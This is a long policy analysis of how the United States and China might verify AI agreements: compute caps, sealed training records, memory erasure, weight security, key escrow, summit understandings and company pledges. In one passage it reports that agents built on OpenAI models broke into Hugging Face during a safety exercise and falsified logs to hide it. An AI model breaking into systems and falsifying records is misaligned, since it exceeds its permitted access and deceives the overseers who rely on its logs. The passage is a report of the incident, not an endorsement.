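AI now speeds up AI research. METR, which evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal work for eleven weeks in 2026 and found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. A cap on training compute might leave much of that acceleration in place.

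Breaches also become harder to detect as the compute requirement falls. Today, breaking a 10^27 FLOP limit within a year would take about 80,000 chips. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, fewer than 10,000 chips could produce an equally capable model just under two years from now, and satellites might no longer find the cluster. If it falls tenfold each year, fewer than 10,000 chips would be enough in about eleven months.

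Training compute is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the older GPT-4.5, because it had concentrated on the later stages of training with a smaller model. A limit set between the two amounts would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed GPT-5, which is generally more capable.

Developers can also improve a model's answers by using more compute at inference, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains. They can do this with chips already in data centres, so neither a ban on large training runs nor a halt to new chip sales would prevent it. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while global compute grew 2.6-fold.

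A limit on the size of each cluster has a similar gap, because developers may be able to spread training over several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that several clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together, and that a state breaking an agreement would have more reason to do this than companies do now. Inspectors might therefore have to watch even fairly small data centres.

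### What a late discovery costs

METR measures AI progress partly by the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's mostly software tasks. If one state secretly kept up that pace while its rival stood still, its relative gain after a detection lag of L months would be

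2^(L / 3.6)

That is about 1.2-fold after one month, threefold after six months and tenfold after a year. The best public models can now complete tasks of up to 27 hours, so six months of hidden development would raise that to about 86 hours.

Battleships gave rivals much longer to react. Japan took four years to build the *Yamato*, so a rival that learned of it six months late still had three and a half years before the ship entered service. Loading Russia's stored warheads onto its land-based missiles would also take years.

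The threefold figure may overstate the practical advantage. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that work inside OpenAI and Google is messier than benchmark tasks. OpenAI's measure of the tasks its models complete grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. A state that has to hide its work may also progress more slowly than companies that don't. But a stronger model could speed up research on its successor, which might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. If the lead would last, even a short lag can be intolerable under the compliance condition.

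A breach can also be quick. If a forbidden training run takes a month, inspectors who visit every quarter might arrive after it has finished. By then the state could have copied the weights, so switching off the chips would not undo the breach.

### Arrangements that need less checking now

The simplest arrangement would be a freeze on visible construction. Both governments would stop building or expanding data centres above, say, 10 megawatts, and each would watch the other by satellite, as Washington and Moscow watched each other's missile launchers after 1972. Each could often spot a breach during construction, before the new site had trained any models. But each would have to trust the other about everything that happened inside existing buildings, including the installation of faster chips.

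A construction freeze would also lock in the current balance, which is far less even than the one in 1972. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, so China would probably want to catch up before agreeing to a freeze.

Short renewable terms would address the way the threshold decays. The parties might agree on a cap for six months and set a lower one at each renewal. If algorithmic progress tripled effective compute every year, effective compute under the cap would grow by a factor of only 1.7 during each term. The parties could also write the reductions into the agreement, for example by dividing the cap by three every year, so that they wouldn't have to bargain over each one. However, if progress were actually tenfold a year, effective compute would still grow 3.3-fold a year.

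Each side would also have to trust the other's account of how efficient its training had become. A state that had secretly improved its efficiency would have reason to argue for a smaller reduction in the cap. As the cap fell, the agreement would cover smaller clusters, and the parties would need better ways to find them.

A state could also offer some of its chips as a hostage by placing them where its rival could stop them if it discovered a breach. One way is to put data centres in a third country. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes another, in which a large training run can start only after every party has approved it with a cryptographic signature. This would remove the detection lag for the chips it covers, since an unapproved run could not begin. But no prototype exists, and designers still have to decide who would hold the keys and what would happen if one party failed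 to respond.

A switch that only stops the chips fits Williamson's advice on hostages better than a data centre on the rival's soil, because the rival could seize and use the data centre. The rival might still threaten to use the switch in an unrelated dispute. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, which would make such threats less credible. Holding some chips hostage also does not stop a state from training on others it keeps elsewhere, so each side would have to trust that the other had no large secret reserve.

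If inspectors are allowed to enter a data centre but not read its code, they can limit how fast data moves between groups of chips. Chips training a model together must exchange far more data than chips answering text questions. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 closely linked chips with only a slow connection to the outside. Such a group could still serve customers but could not efficiently join a larger training run. Each side would still have to trust that the inspectors had seen every connection and every data centre.

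Sealed usage records would let a state postpone disclosure. Yonadav Shavit set out the basic idea in 2023, in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, and Harack and colleagues propose opening such records in a neutral data centre that both sides have inspected. A version for two rival states could work as follows:

1. During training, the data centre regularly saves the model's weights and a record of the data it used.
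2. The state immediately gives its rival a hash of each record, which fixes the contents without revealing them, as in Patton and Podvig's missile silo scheme.
3. After an agreed delay, the rival picks some records at random, and the state opens them in the neutral data centre.
4. Computers there repeat parts of the training and report only whether the records are consistent and the run was within the rules.

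A small sample of records is enough to detect a forbidden run because the records are chosen at random. If a tenth of them came from such a run, 30 random picks would miss all of those only about 4% of the time. This assumes that the records are genuine and cover every chip, but hidden chips leave no records.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic on the link between a data centre and the outside world, so that neither side has to trust the other's chips. The paper does not address undeclared data centres.

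Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that developers could start without a treaty by routinely keeping verifiable records and using them to reassure one another. Outsiders could also check whether each publicly available model matches a recorded training run, but this wouldn't expose a secret government project that released no models.

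Waiting to open the records also delays detection. With a one-year wait, a violation could go undetected for a year, long enough for a tenfold gain at METR's rate. Waiting only a month would shorten that lag but expose the state's newer and more valuable secrets to any weaknesses in the neutral data centre. The prospect of later discovery still gives a government some reason to comply, but less if it expects to be far ahead by then.

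Governments could test some simpler checks on chip exports before relying on them in an agreement. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) discusses video inspections of data centres and audits of how much compute cloud companies supply to each customer. Buyers may accept such checks to get the chips, but a rival that makes its own chips has less reason to accept them.

### How monitoring exposes secrets

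In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the hardest to tell from earthquakes. The War on the Rocks essay *Proving the Negative* (August 2026) points out that each number reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept, rather than a technical calculation.

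Under one agreement discussed in the essay, the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. This would give each side warning without requiring either to stop training. According to the essay, such a deal is plausible if neither side expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. A state that expected such a monopoly would have little reason to give up the advantage of surprise.

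The essay's main argument is that solving one verification problem can make another worse. To show that a training run stayed below a threshold, a state may have to disclose how many chips it has, how it connects them and how heavily it uses them. From a series of such reports, a rival could infer how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable its computers are and how quickly the country could mobilise them in a crisis. Better AI analysis would help the rival make these inferences as well as detect violations. The rival could also store the reports and learn more from them with future tools. If the state disclosed less to protect itself, opponents of the agreement could point to the remaining uncertainty and demand more intrusive checks.

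A sensor that gives a rival more confidence about compliance may also reveal more about everything else, which complicates Coe and Vaynman's suggestion that better sensors would make arms control easier. *Proving the Negative* therefore recommends systems that separate proof of compliance from other information and let the inspected state verify what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre for a similar purpose. Ideally, it would reveal only whether the state had complied, but they accept that no real system would be perfect. According to the essay, whether such filtering could work against a hostile state is conjecture.

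Sealed records could also leak information before anyone opens them. A hash does not reveal how a laboratory trains its models, but the number and timing of the hashes could show when it is training. The state could hide this by submitting the same number at fixed intervals, even when no training was under way. A freeze on visible construction would expose much less, since satellites can already photograph the buildings, but it would give the least assurance about what happens inside them.

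## Promises to guard, delete or share model weights

A freeze on data centres would leave every existing model in use. An agreement that also covered those models would have to limit what states do with the weights, which are harder to monitor than chips because they are only files.

### Why a file is harder to limit than a chip

Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, from 2025, is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its weights. Its 235 billion weights take up 235 gigabytes at one byte each. Supermicro, a server maker, describes a system that holds the one-byte version in the 256 gigabytes of memory on AMD's MI325X chip. Some newer open models are larger, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion weights and takes up about a terabyte at the same precision.

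Copying the weights of Qwen3-235B takes about five seconds over a 400-gigabit link, a normal speed inside an AI data centre, and about half an hour over an ordinary one-gigabit connection. The copy is perfect and the original stays in place, so the owner has no missing file to notice.

Running a model also takes far less compute than training it. Alibaba trained Qwen3-235B on about 36 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and about 22 billion of its weights are active for each token. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active weight per token, and running the model takes two:

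training: 6 × 22 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10^24 operations

running: 2 × 22 billion ≈ 4.4 × 10^10 operations per token

At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per chip per second, the training run would occupy ten thousand chips for about two weeks. Someone with a copy of the weights can skip the training run and start with one server.

A cap on chips would still limit what a government could do with a stolen model, because running a million copies of it as agents would take a great many chips.

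### Not training or deploying a model

Forbidden use of a finished model can be much smaller in scale than a forbidden training run, which ties up a large cluster for weeks. If a company sold access to the model, customers and journalists would notice within hours. But if a ministry used it only internally, or a company used it to help build the next model, outsiders would see a data centre working as usual, and staff would be the most likely to notice.

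Inspectors might also struggle to detect violations. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched uranium, but that a forbidden computation leaves no physical trace to distinguish it from a permitted one.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft for MIRI, sketches a way to check which models a data centre runs. The parties would keep a list of approved models, and nobody could use any other model, even internally. Devices on the data centre's network cables would record its traffic. As with sealed training records, the rival would at first receive only hashes of these records, and could later have random samples rerun to see whether they matched an approved model. Cankaya considers using an approved model for a forbidden purpose the hardest breach, because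 someone then has to judge what the text was for.

The system would not need to catch every breach. A state that wants to stay hidden has reason to comply if

chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

If a party would gain 3 by cheating and lose 10 if caught, the checks must catch cheating more than 30% of the time to deter it. If the gain were 12, no detection rate would be high enough. A mismatch could also come from a software bug or a cosmic ray, so Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on how to investigate one. The design has not yet been built.

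### Deleting a model

Inspectors can watch a government delete a file and still not know whether it has another copy. Researchers have made progress on the narrower problem of showing that a particular machine no longer holds the file.

A *proof of secure erasure* does this by making the machine fill its memory with something else. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, developed three versions and proved them secure under stated assumptions. One of them works roughly like this:

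1. The checker sends the machine a short random seed.
2. From the seed, the machine computes a long series of values, each depending on earlier ones, and writes them over its whole memory.
3. The checker asks for the values at random locations and times each reply.
4. A machine that has kept old data lacks room for some of the values. It would have to recompute them, which takes longer than the time limit allows.

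The time limit also guards against outside help. Earlier methods mostly relied on the machine being cut off from every other computer during the test. Bursuc and colleagues assume only that any helper is too far away to answer in time.

These methods were designed to clear malware from cheap connected devices such as sensors. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) tested seven of them on three such devices, each with at most 440 kilobytes of memory. The protocols were practical, although they could take several seconds on slow devices, and none was best in every setting. A rack of AI servers has about 500 terabytes to fill, roughly a billion times as much.

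samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, a post for the firm Amodo Design, reports early tests on larger machines. On a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, the method overwrote more than 1.9 of the 2 gigabytes of main memory and all of an attached drive. Based on speeds measured on Nvidia H200 chips, samdorey estimates that one tray of a newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes without its disks. Including them could take more than 24 hours, because disks are slow to write to.

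The wipe has to leave a little memory intact so that the machine can keep running. samdorey expects to get this below one gibibyte, which is far too small for a large model, but if every tray kept that much, about 220 trays could hold Qwen3-235B. The wipe also has to cover all the trays and disks at once, or the operator could move the weights from one to another. Network switches have memory too, and nobody has yet worked out how to wipe it.

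The tests assume that a reply takes at most a millisecond. In that time, light in an optical fibre can travel to a machine 100 kilometres away and back. Inspectors would therefore need a tighter time limit or control of the building's cables.

Even a successful proof of erasure does not show what was in the memory beforehand. Gil-Pons and colleagues explain that these protocols also do not aim to defeat forensic recovery of old data. Inspectors could guard against such recovery by having the disks shredded, much as arms control treaties have required bombers to be cut up.

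A more serious problem is that another copy may exist elsewhere. A state could rule this out only if the model had always been kept in a building whose cables and exits inspectors controlled. Wiping every machine there would then be strong evidence that the model was gone. This might work for a future model, but it is too late for any model that exists today.

The owner would also still know how to make the model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that this know-how is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that some of it can be conveyed in a brief conversation. An owner who kept the training data could repeat the run, so deletion would delay them by roughly the time it takes to train the model again. For Qwen3-235B, that would be another two weeks on those ten thousand chips.

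### Keeping weights secure

A government usually wants to protect its best models anyway, so a promise to guard their weights needs little enforcement. But the government or its companies may be unable to keep it. If someone steals the weights, the thief has a strong reason to stay quiet, and the victim may never find out.

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out five levels of security in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report for the research institute RAND.

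| Level | What the defences should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks with moderate effort |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies |

Leading American developers are well short of level 5. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a Financial Times report from 4 December 2026 in which two people familiar with the matter placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. This is weak evidence that none has occurred, because a competent theft would not become public.

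The large size of model weight files can make them harder to steal. Cankaya thinks it far more realistic to keep hidden channels out of a data centre below kilobits per second than to eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, leaking Qwen3-235B would take about 60 years. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) similarly aims to slow covert copying so that it takes days or years instead of minutes or hours. Neither approach would stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a drive.

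Work on level 5 has reached the stage of standards and designs. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first version of their *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in May 2026. In August 2026, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* set out a design for buildings that run finished models, using links that can physically carry data in only one direction. The International AI Safety Report says that some improvements are likely to be fairly quick, but that securing facilities and hardware supply chains would probably take years.

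An agreement could make this problem worse, because states that may not train stronger models have more reason to steal one. The rival that wants proof of good security may also be the most likely thief, so showing it the defences would help it plan a theft. This is an unusually severe case of the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

Even if a company guards its model weights perfectly, it can lose much of their value when competitors train their own models on the answers it sells. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and it is also a normal way to make smaller models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which might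 not look unusual for a busy customer.

In September the American government made a broader accusation. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies and says the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. According to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), China rejected the claims and threatened countermeasures if Washington used them as a pretext to hold back Chinese AI.

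Distilling a model through the company's own service leaves logs on its servers, which stealing the weights may not. But Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers also buy records of other people's conversations with models, and the company would not see those sales. The evidence is also easy to dispute. The American advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, although Anthropic did not release it until late September 2025. This error doesn't refute the wider accusation, but a government accused of breaking an agreement would exploit it.

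### Not publishing weights

If a state or company publishes a model's weights, everyone, including the rival, can see it almost immediately, but nobody can undo the breach. In early 2023 Meta gave researchers limited access to its LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. Meta asked websites to take them down, but copies kept circulating. Anyone with a copy can also remove safeguards that the developer built into the model.

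A leak of this kind would also be hard to blame on a government, which could say, perhaps truthfully, that a hacker or a disgruntled employee was responsible.

Breaking a promise not to publish weights is in one respect less tempting than training a model in secret, because the publisher gains no exclusive use of the model. A country that is behind might still publish to erode the leader's advantage or win users abroad. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) describes Washington and Beijing as converging on support for open models, so neither is likely to promise a general ban on releasing them.

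A promise covering only models that fail agreed tests for dangerous abilities looks more plausible. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper argued in The Wire China in June 2026 that open-weight models are a good starting point for cooperation between the United States and China, because researchers anywhere can download a model and check it against a standard without trusting its developer. They also argued that the two countries share an interest, since a serious incident could turn the public in both against open models. They suggested starting with a working group instead of a treaty.

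Anyone can check an open model, but only after its release, when it is too late to withdraw it. The promise would therefore have to include testing before release, and for that the rival would again have to rely on the developer's word or on a tester both sides accept. A badly chosen test could also miss abilities that users later add with further training.

### Promises to share AI later

A state might accept limits now if the leader promised it a share of what advanced AI eventually brings. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, discusses sharing AI resources as a reason for countries behind the frontier to sign. It adds that leading states might like the idea too, as a way to expand their markets. Proposals differ in what they would share:

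- **Money.** *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) describes a "Windfall Trust" for all living people, which would direct a percentage of the returns from advanced AI to projects that benefit the world.
- **Access.** *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers a model that a US-led group of allies would train together. Users in member states could reach it through a central service, or the project could transfer it to a licensed organisation in each state.
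- **Control.** Some proposals in the treaty review would have countries pool their talent in a joint laboratory, so that control is shared from the beginning.

Powell's result on shifting power applies to all promises to share later, so those promises are weakest if AI turns out to be as powerful as its supporters expect. A company's promise to pay into a trust is somewhat firmer because courts can enforce a contract against a company, but the company's government could change the law.

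The leader can switch off a central service at any time, but it would struggle to take back weights it has handed over, because deletion is so hard to prove. It could hand over an older model every six months while the others observed the limits, much as Iran received its frozen oil money in instalments. Each side would then risk only one instalment at a time. But the leader could not recover models already delivered if the recipient cheated, and each transfer creates another place from which someone could steal or publish the weights.

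Recipients are in a stronger position if the leader still needs something from them. The Netherlands, for example, could withhold ASML's chip-making machines, but most countries have nothing comparable.

### Custody in place of trust

States could also put weights, or the keys to them, beyond the control of either rival. In an *escrow* arrangement, a third party holds an encrypted model and releases it only under agreed conditions. For example, the other side might receive the model if its owner breaks the agreement. The model would then serve as a hostage, but a poor one by Williamson's standard, because it would be so useful to the other side that they would have reason to invent a breach.

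Splitting the key avoids relying on one custodian. Cryptographers have known since 1979 how to divide a key so that, say, any two of three holders can reconstruct it while one alone learns nothing about it. If the United States, China and a neutral country each held a part, neither rival could unlock the model alone, but either could with the neutral country's help. Requiring all three parts would give each holder a veto, but losing any one part would make the model unrecoverable. The method is well tested. ICANN, which coordinates internet addresses, has split the key that protects backups of the internet's master address key among seven people, any five of whom can recover it.

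Iran set a precedent for storage in a third country when it shipped more than 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia in December 2015. That shipment removed the uranium from Iran, but a state that sends model weights to Switzerland may still have a copy at home.

Escrow and split keys share this weakness, since the owner may have kept an unencrypted copy. They work properly only if the weights stay in custody from training onwards. *flex HEGs memo* (2024) proposes security hardware on AI chips that would encrypt weights so that only specified devices could use them. But *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) acknowledges that several technical problems must be solved before such hardware can be effective and secure.

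Someone also has to decrypt the model to run it, so the parties need a computer that none of them can secretly control. Harack and colleagues think a mutually verified data centre is possible within a few years, but it doesn't exist yet. Cankaya suggests three small clusters, one supplied by each rival and one by a third party. All three would receive the same input, and their outputs would be compared before any result could leave. Arms controllers have built something similar on a smaller scale, a system called CIVET that analyses radiation readings from a nuclear warhead and shows inspectors only whether the warhead passed.

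Key splitting works, and engineers have built devices that reveal only a pass or a fail. But no rival governments have publicly reported placing an AI model under joint custody, or even running a trial with an outdated one. Such a trial would be fairly low-risk, since losing an outdated model would do little harm.

### What an interim deal could include

A promise not to publish the weights of the most dangerous models is probably the best candidate for an interim deal, because each side would see a breach at once and neither would have to open its data centres to inspectors. A notice period before any large release would give the other side time to object before the weights became public.

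Each side could also deposit hashes of its current models with an independent body, as Cankaya proposes for future ones. The hashes would reveal almost nothing now. If the two sides later built a trusted place to run tests, each could show that the model it brought matched a hash it had deposited. The deposit would be useful groundwork for such tests, but it would not prove restraint, because a state could leave out its best model.

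The governments could promise to reach a stated security level for model weights by a given date. Keeping that promise would mostly be in each government's own interest, so the other could expect some improvement without depending on it. The country leading in AI could also start sharing older models during an interim deal, provided it would not mind much if they leaked.

Promises to delete existing models or to refrain from using one internally would be much weaker, since the other side would have little chance of discovering a breach. Breaking a promise to share control of a future system would be obvious, but by then the injured side might be too weak to respond. If a government stopped building data centres in return for any of these promises, its rival could see that it had stopped, but the government could not check or enforce the rival's promise.

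## What governments and companies have promised on AI so far

The United States and China have announced understandings on AI after four summits since November 2024. None of these limits compute or requires either country to guard, delete or share model weights. The two governments have agreed that people should control certain military decisions and that officials should talk about AI risks. Some American AI companies have promised more. One promised to stop training stronger models if its safety measures fell behind, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026.

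### How each side described the agreements

War on the Rocks (2026) quotes the official statements of 2024 and September 2026. For the November 2026 meeting in Shenzhen, the American account comes from a television interview with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports. The Chinese account is in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.)

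| Summit | American side | Chinese side |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The same point |
| Beijing, May 2026 | "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" | The same phrase, and a formal dialogue on AI governance |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on "risks and benefits related to SI" and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A dialogue and an incident channel; "AI must be kept under human control" |
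| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | The two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control |

### Human control over nuclear weapons

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but announced no limits on the technology. According to Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), they compared views on the risks, and China objected to American restrictions on its AI industry.

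Six months later, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made their statement on nuclear weapons. The United States gave up little, because Biden had already barred the use of AI to get around existing launch procedures. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* notes that China had resisted making a public declaration until then.

The statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Either country may still use AI to detect incoming missiles, analyse intelligence or advise commanders, uses that War on the Rocks also describes as dangerous. In simulated crises, some language models were more likely to recommend nuclear options. In spring 2026, Washington and Beijing reportedly came close to fighting over an intelligence report that AI had produced and that was false. A president who ordered a launch because of such a report would not break the promise, because a human would still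 have made the decision.

Neither side could see the other breach the Lima statement, because the breach would consist of software and procedures inside some of the most secret systems either country has. As with the 1994 pledge to stop aiming missiles at each other, the parties have little reason to break the promise in peacetime. They might have more reason if they feared that a first strike would kill their leaders. For that situation, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that could pass on a launch order after the leadership was dead, though it is generally understood to have kept officers in the loop. Neither the United States nor China is known to have accused the other of breaking the Lima statement, but this isn't evidence of compliance, since neither could detect a breach.

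### Talks and an incident channel

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes an agreement to build stable relations "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". Days later, Beijing confirmed that the two countries would hold formal talks on AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). Both countries were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI.

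The talks began in September as part of trade negotiations, and China's commerce ministry called them the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the talks. Bessent said afterwards that he wanted the two sides to agree on the leading dangers, such as uncontrollable agents or hackers who work for no government, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*.

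Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the two governments announced the dialogue and the incident channel. The announcement did not require either government to slow down. Trump told reporters the US was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He also said the US led China by at least a year and that he was "not looking to open it up".

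The channel could still be useful. VOA cites a Reuters report that, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to hide the break-in. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company in the same way, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. A call from Washington would at least give Beijing another explanation, though Chinese officials would have to decide whether to believe it.

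The governments need to define an incident to use the channel. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu asking whether the term covers a stolen model, a market crash or an intrusion that used AI. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other.

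Some on the Chinese side want firmer rules. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television, says the November talks should settle which incidents countries must report, how quickly, and what happens if they don't. Such rules would be difficult to enforce, because a government that kept quiet about an incident on its own territory would probably be found out only if the damage spread abroad or somebody leaked it.

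War on the Rocks classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and avoid accidental conflict. The essay distinguishes them from arms control because they restrain neither country's AI development, and partly because nobody verifies or enforces them. The first reason is stronger, since the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991 and 1992 also had no verification and still removed thousands of warheads. The essay's closest precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 and used during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. The hotline limited no weapons, but it gave the two governments a quick way to explain what they were doing.

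### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The Chinese account says that AI should remain under human control, but its passage on AI doesn't mention the military.

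Bessent also described the agreement in two ways. In one version, humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". That could rule out weapons that many armed forces are developing or already have, such as drones that pick their own targets or ship defences that fire at incoming missiles automatically. In the other version, people need only be involved in launching a major military operation. This would change almost nothing, because it is hard to think of a government that would want to leave that decision to a machine.

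TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. It would not be obvious from an attack whether a person had authorised it, and a government accused of a breach could name an officer who had given approval. SALT I had a similar gap because the negotiators never agreed on what counted as a heavy missile, but Washington could at least measure the Soviet missiles and object to their size.

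The understanding did not affect the contest over chips. On 16 November, three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. The rule broke no promise, since neither government had promised the other anything about compute. It reflects Washington's current approach to limiting Chinese AI, which is to deny China chips rather than offer to hold back American development in return.

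### The exchange due in November

In September the White House said the next exchange on AI would take place by November, while Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) said it would be in November. Bessent expected the meeting in Shenzhen to advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he hoped the two sides would share methods for testing advanced models before release.

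Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, but the formal exchange seems to have been a separate event. The Taiwanese news site United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November, and the Chinese news outlet Caixin described it as upcoming on 24 November. As of early December, there was no public report that it had taken place.

The officials may have met without saying so, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange. A short delay would also mean little, since summits and their follow-up meetings are often postponed. But a missed meeting date is almost the only breach of these four agreements that outsiders could detect.

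### A promise to stop, and its withdrawal

Companies have made promises that would be much more expensive to keep. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause training of more powerful models if their abilities outpaced its safety measures. The promise did not depend on what OpenAI or Google did, and no outsider could enforce it.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with one without this commitment. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments did not make sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. Under the new policy, the company would consider a delay if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.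 It also promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models.

Critics reply that the old promise was valuable because it applied even when keeping it would hurt Anthropic. On 18 November 2026, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the statement accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. Any developer can make Anthropic's argument about less careful rivals, and if all of them do, none will stop.

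A pause by one company would probably have slowed the field only a little, and that company would have lost customers and staff. But Anthropic could have foreseen this in 2023, when it already had strong competitors. It had promised to hold back whether or not anyone else did. In the formal models, this is rarely in a player's interest, so the promise was never self-enforcing. The new condition makes a delay less damaging to the company but also less likely, because several companies can be close to the front and none may be sure that it is ahead.

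In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards it requires for dangerous AI abilities. The revised framework lets OpenAI relax those requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, publicly announce the change to its requirements, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. This resembles an escape clause in a treaty, except that OpenAI decides for itself whether the conditions are met.

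### Slowing down together

If no company wants to stop alone, companies might agree to slow down together. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies called for tools to control the pace of AI development. They couldn't make commitments on behalf of their employers, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has offered to slow down unconditionally.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other American AI executives argued that development might need to be "paced" if models outstripped the safeguards. Amodei wants an independent evaluator inside each laboratory, with the same access as an employee while a model is in training. If the model showed certain dangerous abilities, it would trigger a checkpoint. This goes further than anything the American and Chinese governments have agreed to, because an outsider could see a problem before the model was finished.

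Amodei combined pacing with measures to keep the United States ahead, including blocking chip sales to China, restricting unauthorised distillation and preventing the theft of model weights. Asked about this on 14 September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that threat narratives and vicious competition would only disrupt the global governance of AI. Zhao reads the reply as an objection to the framing, which leaves open what Beijing thinks of pacing itself.

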